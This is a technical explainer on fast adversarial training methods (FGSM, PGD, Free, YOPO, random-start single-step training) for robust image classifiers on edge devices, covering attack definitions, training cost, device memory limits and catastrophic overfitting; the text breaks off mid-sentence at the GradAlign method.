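# Fast adversarial training as a defence for small models on edge devices

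## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the limits of small devices

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter its answer. At every step, an attack algorithm changes the training inputs to make the current model fail, and the model then trains on the changed inputs. Running the attack takes a lot of computation. Fast adversarial training is a group of variants that reduce this computation, either by using only about one extra gradient computation per update or by reusing gradients that training has computed anyway. These variants appeal to people with little hardware to train on. They are also often considered for robust classifiers on phones, sensors and microcontrollers, although faster training does not by itself make the resulting network smaller or faster to run.

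An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes the use of adversarial examples against a deployed model as an evasion attack. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on linear spam filters in 2004, and around 2013 two groups independently showed how to use gradients to construct adversarial examples for neural networks. Attackers can also alter physical objects. In one demonstration that NIST describes, black and white stickers on road signs caused a classifier to misidentify the signs.

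### The perturbation budget

"Slightly" needs a number. For images the usual choice is a cap on how far any single pixel value may move. This cap is the perturbation budget, ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition formally. Let a classifier compute a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and answer with the highest-scoring class, and let it classify $x$ correctly as class $c$. Then a valid input $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

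$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change in any one coordinate, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. A common budget is ε = 8/255. Ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this lets every value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack, with a specified budget, is applied to each input. The choice of attack matters because a better one might find adversarial examples that the first missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is.

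### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

Training a network means computing the gradient of a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ with respect to the weights θ and moving the weights so that the loss on input $x$ with label $y$ falls. An attacker who knows the weights can run the same backpropagation one stage further, down to the input, and move the pixels so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

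$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every pixel up or down by the full budget in whichever direction the gradient at $x$ indicates will raise the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With a budget of 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%.

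Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps instead of one large one. PGD-k repeats the following update k times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for this kind of budget clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can change direction when the slope does. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started each run from a random point inside the budget. For training on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of two levels each, with a budget of eight levels.

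PGD has settings, and a poor choice of settings makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove that choice. It is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that maximises the usual cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, one that does not change when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant, aimed in turn at nine specific wrong classes;
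- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into a wrong class, again for nine target classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that reads only the model's output scores and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs each gradient-based attack for 100 iterations per run and counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. It uses different kinds of attack because some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without eliminating adversarial examples (gradient masking). An attack that doesn't use gradients can then succeed where PGD fails. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. The drop was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one, and any AutoAttack figure is best read that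 way.

### Training as a min–max problem

NIST lists adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion attacks, and notes that it lowers accuracy. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that most increases the loss for a given input and fixed weights. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss on an input were small enough, no allowed change to that input could fool the model. In practice an attack only approximates the maximum, and the choice between training methods that need less compute and those that need more is mainly a choice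 of how good that approximation should be.

One update with PGD-7 on a batch of images goes like this:

1. Add random noise to each image, within the budget of eight levels per pixel value.
2. Run the network forward, compute the loss against the true labels, and backpropagate to the pixels. The weights stay fixed.
3. Move every pixel value two levels in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip it back into the budget.
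4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Run the network on the finished adversarial images with their original, correct labels, backpropagate to the weights, and make an ordinary weight update.

The trainer then discards the adversarial images because they were made against the old weights. It makes new ones against the updated weights for the next batch.

Step 5 needs justification because the worst-case δ depends on the weights, but the update treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because common neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments for this step, and in their runs the adversarial loss fell steadily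 during training.

Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Under attack with ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20, so a robust accuracy figure is of little use unless the attack is named. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a network from the same group, and its accuracy fell from 87.14% to 44.04%. Results have improved since, mostly on large models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones. Its robust CIFAR-10 models have clean accuracies between 82% and 94%, and between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack at the same ε.

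### When one step is enough

Adversarial training with PGD-7 takes eight forward and backward passes per weight update, seven to build the attack and one to update the weights. Ordinary training takes one, and training with FGSM takes two. Whether FGSM can replace PGD depends on the shape of the loss around each input. For a linear classifier, it can do so exactly.

Take three inputs, weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and bias $b = -1$. The classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$ and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.8)$ with true label $y = +1$. The margin, meaning the score multiplied by the true label, is

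$$m = 1.2 - 0.4 + 0.4 - 1 = 0.2,$$

so the answer is right. Now let an attacker move each input by up to ε = 0.1. A change δ shifts the margin by $2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 0.5\delta_3$. Each term involves one input only, so the attacker can deal with them separately: lower the first input, raise the second, lower the third, each by the full 0.1. The three contributions are −0.2, −0.1 and −0.05. The margin falls by 0.35, to −0.15, and the classifier is wrong. In general the worst shift is

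$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,(w\cdot\delta) = -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

here 0.1 × 3.5.

FGSM finds the same worst-case change without a search. With the logistic loss $L = \log(1+e^{-m})$, the gradient with respect to the input is $-y\,w/(1+e^{m})$, which is about (−0.90, 0.45, −0.23) at $m = 0.2$. Its signs are (−, +, −), and multiplying them by ε gives exactly the worst change, which raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.77. The factor $1/(1+e^{m})$ is always positive, so it never affects the signs, and the result holds for every input and every budget. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that FGSM gives the exact worst case for logistic regression, so further steps cannot increase the loss.

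Random noise of the same size is much weaker. Only two of the eight ways to move all three inputs by exactly 0.1 flip the answer. The gap widens with the number of inputs, because random contributions tend to cancel while chosen ones add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even with an average absolute weight of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can shift a linear score by about 0.96. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes adding up in this way, rather than some unusual nonlinearity, explain most of the vulnerability of neural networks. When they trained a network on images with random noise added instead of on FGSM examples, it still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

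One input is enough to show the unfavourable case for FGSM. Suppose the loss changes by $\delta - 10\delta^2$ when the input moves by δ, and the budget is again 0.1. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 0.1, where the loss has changed by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The largest increase within the budget is 0.025, at δ = 0.05, which PGD reaches in two steps of 0.025. If the budget were 0.01, the curvature would hardly matter and FGSM's single step would land on the worst point.

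A single gradient step is enough only where the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget ε. Mądry and colleagues observed this in real networks. For small ε, FGSM examples were close to those from PGD and reasonable to train on. For larger ε, networks trained on FGSM examples fitted those examples but had no robustness to PGD. Researchers call a sudden loss of this robustness during training catastrophic overfitting, and it is the main hazard of the fast methods.

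### What a small device can hold

An edge device runs a model where the data is produced instead of sending the data to a server. These devices vary so enormously in memory, storage and speed that advice that suits a phone can be useless for a microcontroller board. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a common board, the NUCLEO-L4R5ZI, with 640 KB of memory, 2 MB of storage and a 120 MHz clock. A Samsung Galaxy S24 phone has 8 GB of memory, 512 GB of storage and a 3.2 GHz clock.

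A microcontroller stores a model's weights in flash and the intermediate results of each layer, called activations, in working memory. The number of parameters determines how much flash the model needs but is a poor guide to how much working memory it needs. According to *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024), a review of the field, activations are the main bottleneck. MobileNetV2, a network for phones, has 4.2 times fewer parameters than a ResNet but needs 2.3 times the peak memory at inference. Even with 8-bit weights and activations, MobileNetV2 needs 5.3 times the memory available on the microcontroller in the comparison.

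Many microcontrollers also lack hardware for floating-point numbers, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), so developers convert networks to int8, storing and computing weights and activations as 8-bit integers. *EdgeMark* (Hasanpour, Kirkegaard and Fafoutis, 2025) surveyed the software that puts networks on such devices and found that int8 was the only optimisation in wide use. Int8 cuts the storage per parameter from four bytes to one. On the NUCLEO board, which has a floating-point unit, switching the unit on sped up ordinary floating-point networks by 85% to 850%, while int8 networks with an optimised library did not need it. A robust model on a device is therefore usually a rounded copy of the network that was trained and tested.

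Latency and energy are the remaining limits. The benchmark networks for microcontrollers use between 0.1 and 10 millijoules per inference, which a sensor may have to draw from a small battery. On a microcontroller, the number of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication plus one addition) predicts both latency and energy fairly well. It predicts them less well on a phone's accelerator chip, where moving data can take longer than the arithmetic.

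The usual reference network for microcontrollers is the CIFAR-10 classifier in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021), a suite developed with more than 50 organisations. The classifier is a cut-down ResNet, often called ResNet-8, that takes up 96 KB as a file and must reach 85% clean accuracy. Hasanpour and colleagues count 78,666 parameters and 12.6 million multiply-accumulates. A phone-class example is the smallest model in *MobileNetV4* (Qin, Leichner and colleagues, 2024), which has 3.8 million parameters and uses 0.2 billion multiply-accumulates. It reaches 73.8% accuracy on the 1,000-class ImageNet photographs and takes 2.4 milliseconds per image on the processor of a Pixel 6.

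ResNet-18, which research on adversarial training often calls small, has 11,689,512 parameters in the ImageNet version listed by the PyTorch software library. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives 11.2 million for the CIFAR-10 version, about 140 times as many as ResNet-8 has. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need more than five times the NUCLEO board's storage.

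| Network | Class of device | Task | Parameters | Weights at one byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | microcontroller | spoken keywords | 24,908 | 25 KB |
| ResNet-8 | microcontroller | CIFAR-10 | 78,666 | 79 KB |
| MobileNetV1, reduced | microcontroller | person in view or not | 221,794 | 222 KB |
| MobileNetV4-Conv-S | phone | ImageNet | 3.8 million | 3.8 MB |
| ResNet-18 | for comparison | CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | 11.2 MB |

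### Two separate budgets

Everything in the table concerns inference, the running of a finished network. Training also takes processor time, electricity and waiting, but usually on a different machine. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested attacks and defences on int8 and 16-bit networks for microcontrollers. They point out that such devices still only run inference, while most training happens in cloud-like environments. Defences that act during training are therefore easy to carry over to these devices, since they need no extra computing power at inference. A defence that filters inputs before classification adds computation on the device for every input.

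Adversarial training changes the values of a model's weights but not their number. ResNet-8 performs the same 12.6 million multiply-accumulates per image whether it is trained ordinarily, with PGD-7 or with a single-step method. Inference can still require more computation indirectly, because robust classification takes more capacity than ordinary classification, and a developer who wants more robustness may choose a larger network. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM cuts the passes per training update from eight to two, which reduces computation during training but not on the microcontroller.

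## How fast adversarial training cuts the cost of robust training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into running the attack, so counting passes gives a good first estimate of training time. If a forward run and the backpropagation after it count as one pass, each update takes 11 passes with PGD-10, eight with PGD-7, two with a single attack step and one in ordinary training. If every pass took the same time and nothing else took any, single-step training would be 5.5 times as fast as PGD-10 training, four times as fast as PGD-7 training and half as fast as ordinary training.

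Some measurements closely match the speedup predicted by counting passes. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned a large pretrained image model with both FGSM and PGD-7, and FGSM took a quarter of the time on average. The speedup was smaller in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which ran more than twenty methods in a single codebase. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,902 seconds with one step from a random start. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than pass counting predicts for PGD-7, and further below what it predicts for PGD-10.

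The ratio shrinks because some of the work in each update has nothing to do with the attack. Timings from Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, allow an estimate of how much. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, PGD-2 training took 2,053 minutes and PGD-7 training 5,157. Five extra attack steps therefore cost 3,104 minutes, or about 621 each. Taking two steps' worth off the PGD-2 time leaves 811 minutes, which is exactly what they measured for ordinary training. So for k attack steps,

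$$T(k) \approx 811 + 621k \ \text{minutes}.$$

An ordinary update takes longer than an attack step because it includes work that happens only once per update, such as loading the images and changing the weights. An attack step also needs gradients only for the pixels, so an implementation can skip computing the weight gradients until the last pass. By this formula, single-step training would take 1,432 minutes and PGD-10 about 7,020, a ratio of 4.9 instead of 5.5.

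Small networks probably lose more of the theoretical gain than this. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) found a smaller reduction in time than in arithmetic for one of its language models, and attributed the difference to fixed overheads such as starting GPU operations and moving data. These overheads take up a larger share of the time when a network does less arithmetic per pass.

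### Replaying a batch: Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues found a way to do without separate attack passes. Backpropagation has to travel from the loss back to the first layer anyway, and continuing to the pixels adds little. Their method, Free adversarial training, takes the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the attack from the same pass. The catch is that each image then gets only one attack step per visit, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row:

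1. Add the current change δ to the images, run the network forward, and backpropagate once to both weights and pixels.
2. Update the weights.
3. Move δ by the full budget ε in the direction of the pixel gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.
4. After m rounds, load the next batch and start it from the δ left over from the previous one.

The method divides the number of epochs (runs through the training set) by m, so the total number of weight updates stays the same as in ordinary training. The attack is always slightly out of date, because the weights change between computing the pixel gradient and using the new δ.

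This did little harm on CIFAR-10. With a wide ResNet and m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7. The network reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255, while the PGD-7 network reached 87.3% and 45.8%. Fewer replays improved clean accuracy but weakened the defence, giving 91.5% clean accuracy and 33.9% under PGD-20 with m = 2. Replay itself has a drawback, since the network sees fewer fresh images between updates. When Shafahi and colleagues replayed batches in ordinary training, clean accuracy fell slightly for small m and drastically for large m.

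The method also made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible on a single workstation. A ResNet-50 trained with m = 4 reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD-50 at ε = 2/255 after less than 50 hours on four GPUs, whereas earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs. At ε = 4/255, PGD-2 training took 3.5 times as long but reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 31.8% for the faster method.

"Free" also means free relative to an ordinary training run of 13 hours. If ordinary training can be finished in far fewer updates, the baseline is much lower, and the replay method has trouble matching it because with so few updates it makes very few distinct visits to each image.

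### Confining the attack to the first layer: YOPO

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, kept several attack steps per update and made most of them cheap. Their method, YOPO, splits the network into its first layer $f_0$ and everything after it, $g$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack needs is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L = p \cdot \nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta), \qquad p = \nabla_{f_0} L\big(g(f_0(x+\delta)), y\big).$$

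The factor p describes how the loss responds to the first layer's output, and computing it takes a full pass. The other factor involves only the first layer. In each of m rounds, YOPO computes p once and holds it fixed for n attack steps, which run through only the first layer. With five rounds of two steps, YOPO-5-2 takes as many attack steps as PGD-10 but makes only five full passes. It also adds up the weight gradients from all rounds and applies the sum at the end of the batch, whereas PGD uses only its final images to update the weights.

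Holding p fixed is a good approximation when the later layers respond almost linearly to the small steps taken within a round. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) treats the frozen p as an error in the attack's gradient and proves convergence results for training with it. However, if the first layer is a plain convolution with no nonlinearity, both factors stay constant within a round, so all n steps point the same way and amount to one longer step. Zhang and colleagues note that Free training is essentially YOPO with n = 1, except that YOPO waits until it has finished with the batch before it updates the weights.

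On CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet, YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes to train and reached 48.0% accuracy under PGD-20. PGD-10 training took 2,713 minutes and reached 47.0%, and ordinary training took 233 minutes. YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10, but cutting the passes per update from 11 to five accounts for a factor of only 2.2. Most of the rest comes from training for 40 epochs instead of 105. The more aggressive YOPO-3-5 took 299 minutes, but its robust accuracy was about five points lower than that of YOPO-5-3.

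Free training with m = 8 took 667 minutes in the same comparison and reached 47.0%. Shafahi and colleagues later got 48.0% by training the same architecture with m = 10 and YOPO's batch size, so free training and YOPO differ much more in speed than in robustness.

### One step from a random start

Free training uses full-size FGSM steps and produces networks that resist PGD, but networks trained on plain FGSM examples did not. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) suspected that the starting point explained the difference. Plain FGSM starts from the unmodified image, while Free training starts from a change left over from an earlier step. There is little reason to think that a change made for one batch suits the next, so perhaps any non-zero start would work.

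On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM training from the unmodified image gave 0% robust accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4%, and starting from random noise gave 44.0%. Random noise takes almost no computation to generate, so the replays were unnecessary.

One update in their method works as follows:

1. For every pixel value, draw a starting change δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
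2. Run the network on x + δ and backpropagate to the pixels.
3. Move each value by a step α = 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the total change to between −ε and ε.
4. Run the network on the resulting images with their correct labels, backpropagate to the weights, and update them.

Robust accuracy depends on the step size α. At ε = 8/255, the recommended α is 10/255. When the gradient pushes a pixel value upwards, the change ends at the limit of +8 levels if its random start was −2 or higher, and between +2 and +8 if it started lower. About 62% of the values therefore land on the edge of the budget, and the rest stay inside it. This step size raised robust accuracy to 46.1%. With α = 16/255, every value lands on the edge, whatever its start, and robust accuracy was 0% again. Wong and colleagues, who coined the term catastrophic overfitting for such failures, suspected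 that a network trained only on changes of exactly −ε, 0 or +ε learns to resist those changes but not the ones in between.

Two further techniques came from DAWNBench, a competition in fast and cheap ordinary training. The first is a schedule for the learning rate, which scales the weight updates. The rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum over the first half of training and falls back to zero over the second. For single-step training on CIFAR-10, the maximum was 0.2, with batches of 128 images. Such a schedule lets a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second technique is mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. This reduces memory use and saves time on GPUs with hardware built for 16-bit arithmetic.

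In 2020, fast adversarial training brought a ResNet-18 variant to 45% accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after six minutes on one consumer GPU. A ResNet-50 reached 43% on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 after 12 hours on four GPUs. Free adversarial training had needed 10 hours to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet.

Wong and colleagues also checked a small convolutional network for MNIST with an exact solver, which can prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget. At a budget of 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of images for the network trained with FGSM and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. This rules out the possibility that PGD attacks had failed to find the adversarial examples, at least for this easy task and this budget.

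### How much the single step contributed

The comparison between six minutes and ten hours mixes several changes. The ten-hour run used a larger network, a long schedule and ordinary precision. Wong and colleagues also gave Free and PGD-7 training the fast schedule, mixed precision and the smaller network, and measured how long each took to reach 45% under PGD:

| Method | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
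|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 13.1 | 80, counting replays | 17.4 |
| One step, random start | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

The seconds per epoch for PGD-7, Free and single-step training are almost exactly in the ratio 8 : 1 : 2, as counting passes predicts. Single-step training was four times faster than PGD-7 per epoch, but it needed 15 epochs instead of ten, so it was only 2.8 times faster overall. The original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Changing the network, schedule and precision therefore made PGD-7 training about 284 times faster, and switching to single-step training gave the further factor of 2.8. When both methods used these changes, PGD-7 took no longer than Free training.

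Free training benefited less from the short schedule. *SORA* (2026), a comparison of fast methods, still uses Wong and colleagues' settings for free training: eight replays, ten epochs of distinct batches and a maximum learning rate of 0.04.

The 45% threshold also overstates how well single-step training compares with PGD. In longer runs with the same techniques, PGD-7 reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while single-step training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. The claim that one step is as effective as PGD holds against older PGD results, but not against PGD training with the same modern schedule.

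On ImageNet, mixed precision cut the single-step run from 14.6 to 12.1 hours and would have cut the Free run from 52 to 39 hours. Most of the remaining gap came from the single-step run needing only 15 epochs, with the early ones on smaller images. When Wong and colleagues gave Free training the same recipe and about the same amount of computation at ε = 4/255, it reached at most 27.8% robust accuracy, against 30.2% for single-step training. They had not tuned the recipe for Free training and warn against reading too much into the difference.

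Given these figures, a short schedule and, where the GPU supports it, mixed precision are the first changes to make when training a small network on one GPU, because they speed up every method. With them in place, PGD-7 may already be fast enough, and single-step training would then cut the time by a further factor of about three.

### Costs that remain

Using fewer attack steps does not lower peak memory, the most memory a training run needs at any moment. According to *Less Memory Means smaller GPUs* (2024), memory use peaks at the end of the forward pass, when the activations of all layers are stored for backpropagation. PGD can release these activations after each attack step, so the tenth step needs no more memory than the first. Pan and Yao measured the same peak of 1.39 GB for PGD training with weight averaging and for single-step training from a random start.

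Adversarial training can need more memory than ordinary training, depending on the implementation. *MorphStrata* (2026) measured two to three times as much for its time-series models, because the attack loop kept perturbations and gradients in memory together. Smaller batches reduce memory use, since activation memory is proportional to batch size.

Finding good settings takes extra compute too. Wong and colleagues arrived at the six-minute run by tuning the maximum learning rate separately for each method and trying a range of schedule lengths, with three runs for each. The step size also needs checking, because 10/255 worked best and 16/255 failed completely.

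Some runs fail even with reasonable settings. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a control version of its method with an ordinary FGSM step in three runs that differed only in their random seed, and one collapsed. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. But if a third of runs failed and the developer noticed only at the end, each success would take 1.5 runs on average, which would reduce a fourfold speed-up to about 2.7-fold.

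### Training on the device itself

Developers sometimes want to train on the device itself, because the data is private or because conditions differ from device to device. For small networks, the obstacle is usually memory. *BioTrain* (2026) notes that many edge devices have enough compute for full backpropagation but not enough memory to hold the activations and gradients. Its system fine-tunes networks for body signals using under 1 MB of memory and under 50 milliwatts of power. *Efficient Deep Learning Infrastructures for Embedded Computing Systems* (2024), a survey, lists adversarial training for on-device learning as a topic for future research.

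The usual way to save memory and time is to train only the last layers, which conflicts with adversarial training. In *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026) connected a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, to an accelerator chip. The chip ran all but the last layer of a ResNet-18 in int8, and the Pi's processor trained the last layer. This cut the time per CIFAR-100 image from 93 to 6 milliseconds and the energy from 526 to 39 millijoules, with almost no loss of accuracy. But backpropagation stops at the chip, so no gradient reaches the pixels and neither FGSM nor PGD can run through the accelerator.

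The Pi's processor could instead run the whole network, but slowly. The forward run takes nearly all of the 93 milliseconds. If backpropagation takes about twice as long as the forward run, a single-step adversarial update needs roughly 0.56 seconds per image, and 15 epochs over 50,000 images take almost five days. PGD-10 would take nearly four weeks. ResNet-8 on small CIFAR images needs about 1/144 of the multiply-accumulates, so the single-step run would take about an hour if time fell in proportion. Robust training of a very small network is therefore plausible on this class of device, where using a fast method makes a large difference.

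Memory need not be a barrier for the attack itself. Backpropagating through a convolution to its input requires the layer's weights but not its stored activations, which are used only to compute the weight gradient. A ReLU, the most common nonlinearity, requires storing one bit per value. Methods that train a few added weights and freeze the rest can therefore save memory. *MemFLoRA* (2026) adds small trainable adapters to convolutional networks and reports 95% to 97% less peak training memory than full fine-tuning, though for ordinary adaptation, not adversarial training.

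Most work that combines adversarial training with edge devices is in federated learning. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. In federated adversarial training, the devices also generate adversarial examples against their local copies and train on them. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain–computer interfaces, uses FGSM to generate these examples because the devices have little computing power. *Lorica* (2025) has the devices send small adapter updates. It also considers malicious participants, which could weaken the shared model's robustness by uploading harmful updates.

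In *FedProphet*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) addressed the memory limit. Training their CIFAR-10 network, a VGG16, takes 302 MB, and they assumed that some devices have as little as 60 MB to spare. Such a device can swap data between memory and storage, but each pass then requires slow transfers, and adversarial training needs many passes. A smaller model avoids the transfers but is less accurate. In their tests, a network that needed a fifth of the memory reached 66.6% clean accuracy and 54.3% under PGD-20, compared with 79.7% and 56.8% for the large one.

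FedProphet instead cuts the large network into seven modules and trains them in order. Each module gets a temporary output layer to give it its own loss. The devices run PGD-10 on the module's input, which is the image for the first module and the output of the already trained modules for later ones. An extra term in the loss limits how much a small change can grow as it passes through a module, so that robust modules form a robust network when combined. With a mixed pool of devices, the network reached 77.8% clean accuracy and 59.2% under PGD-20, with 80% less memory. Total training time fell by a factor of between 1.9 and 10.8 across four settings. Tang and colleagues emulated the devices, and the CIFAR-10 run still took about 26 hours. A single-step attack, which they did not use, would further reduce the number of passes.

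Sixty megabytes is realistic for a phone but about a hundred times the 640 KB of memory on the NUCLEO microcontroller board. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) counts the memory needed for full adversarial training in 32-bit numbers: four bytes per parameter for the weight, four for its gradient and, with the usual momentum optimiser, four for the running average of past gradients. ResNet-8, the smallest standard image classifier for microcontrollers, has 78,666 parameters and so needs 944 KB before any activations. Full adversarial training of this kind therefore needs another machine even for ResNet-8, whichever attack it uses.

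## How single-step training collapses, and how to detect and stop it

A single-step training run can go well for twenty epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness within a few dozen batches. Accuracy on the training examples rises while this happens, so a developer who watches only that number will mistake the collapse for progress. Very small networks can collapse too. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed a collapse on CIFAR-10 in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters.

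### What the training log shows

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then the two attacks had been almost equally strong, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

After a collapse, accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy, which means the training attack is making images easier to classify. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained networks for 200 epochs using single-step attacks from a random start. On average, the finished networks correctly classified 84.5% of clean test images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.1% of PGD-50 examples.

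Logging robust accuracy once per epoch is too infrequent to show how a collapse unfolds, and it can miss a short one. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, followed a run at ε = 16/255 update by update and found that robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 updates. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, tested a network every ten batches and found that robust accuracy dropped suddenly and recovered a few batches later, in a run whose per-epoch log looked healthy. They concluded that random starts help mainly by making recovery likely. Recovery does not always last, though. One run by Kim and colleagues collapsed at epoch 22, was robust again from epoch 45, and permanently lost its robustness after epoch 72.

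Longer runs and larger perturbation budgets (ε) make collapse more likely. Li and colleagues started 25 random-start runs on a 100-epoch schedule, and every one collapsed before epoch 70. The short schedules behind the fastest results therefore also leave less time for a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Free adversarial training and PGD-2 training also collapsed, at larger budgets.

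Robust overfitting is a slow decline in test robustness late in a long run. It is a different problem from the collapse of single-step training, and it also affects multi-step training. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the robust accuracy of a network trained with PGD fell from 47.8% at its best to 42.5% at the end of 200 epochs.

### The loss stops being nearly linear

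Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close to linear the loss is within the budget by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

This gradient alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and is close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. In the ResNet-18 run, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when training collapsed. An untrained ResNet-18 starts at about 0.85, which explains why single-step training works at first.

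The four-filter network shows how little it takes to destroy alignment. During the collapse, one filter turned into an edge detector of a kind that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. A small random change to the image was then enough to switch many of the network's ReLU units on or off, and so to turn the gradient. Setting this one filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters like this in deep networks, so they penalised poor alignment directly. Their method, GradAlign, trains on

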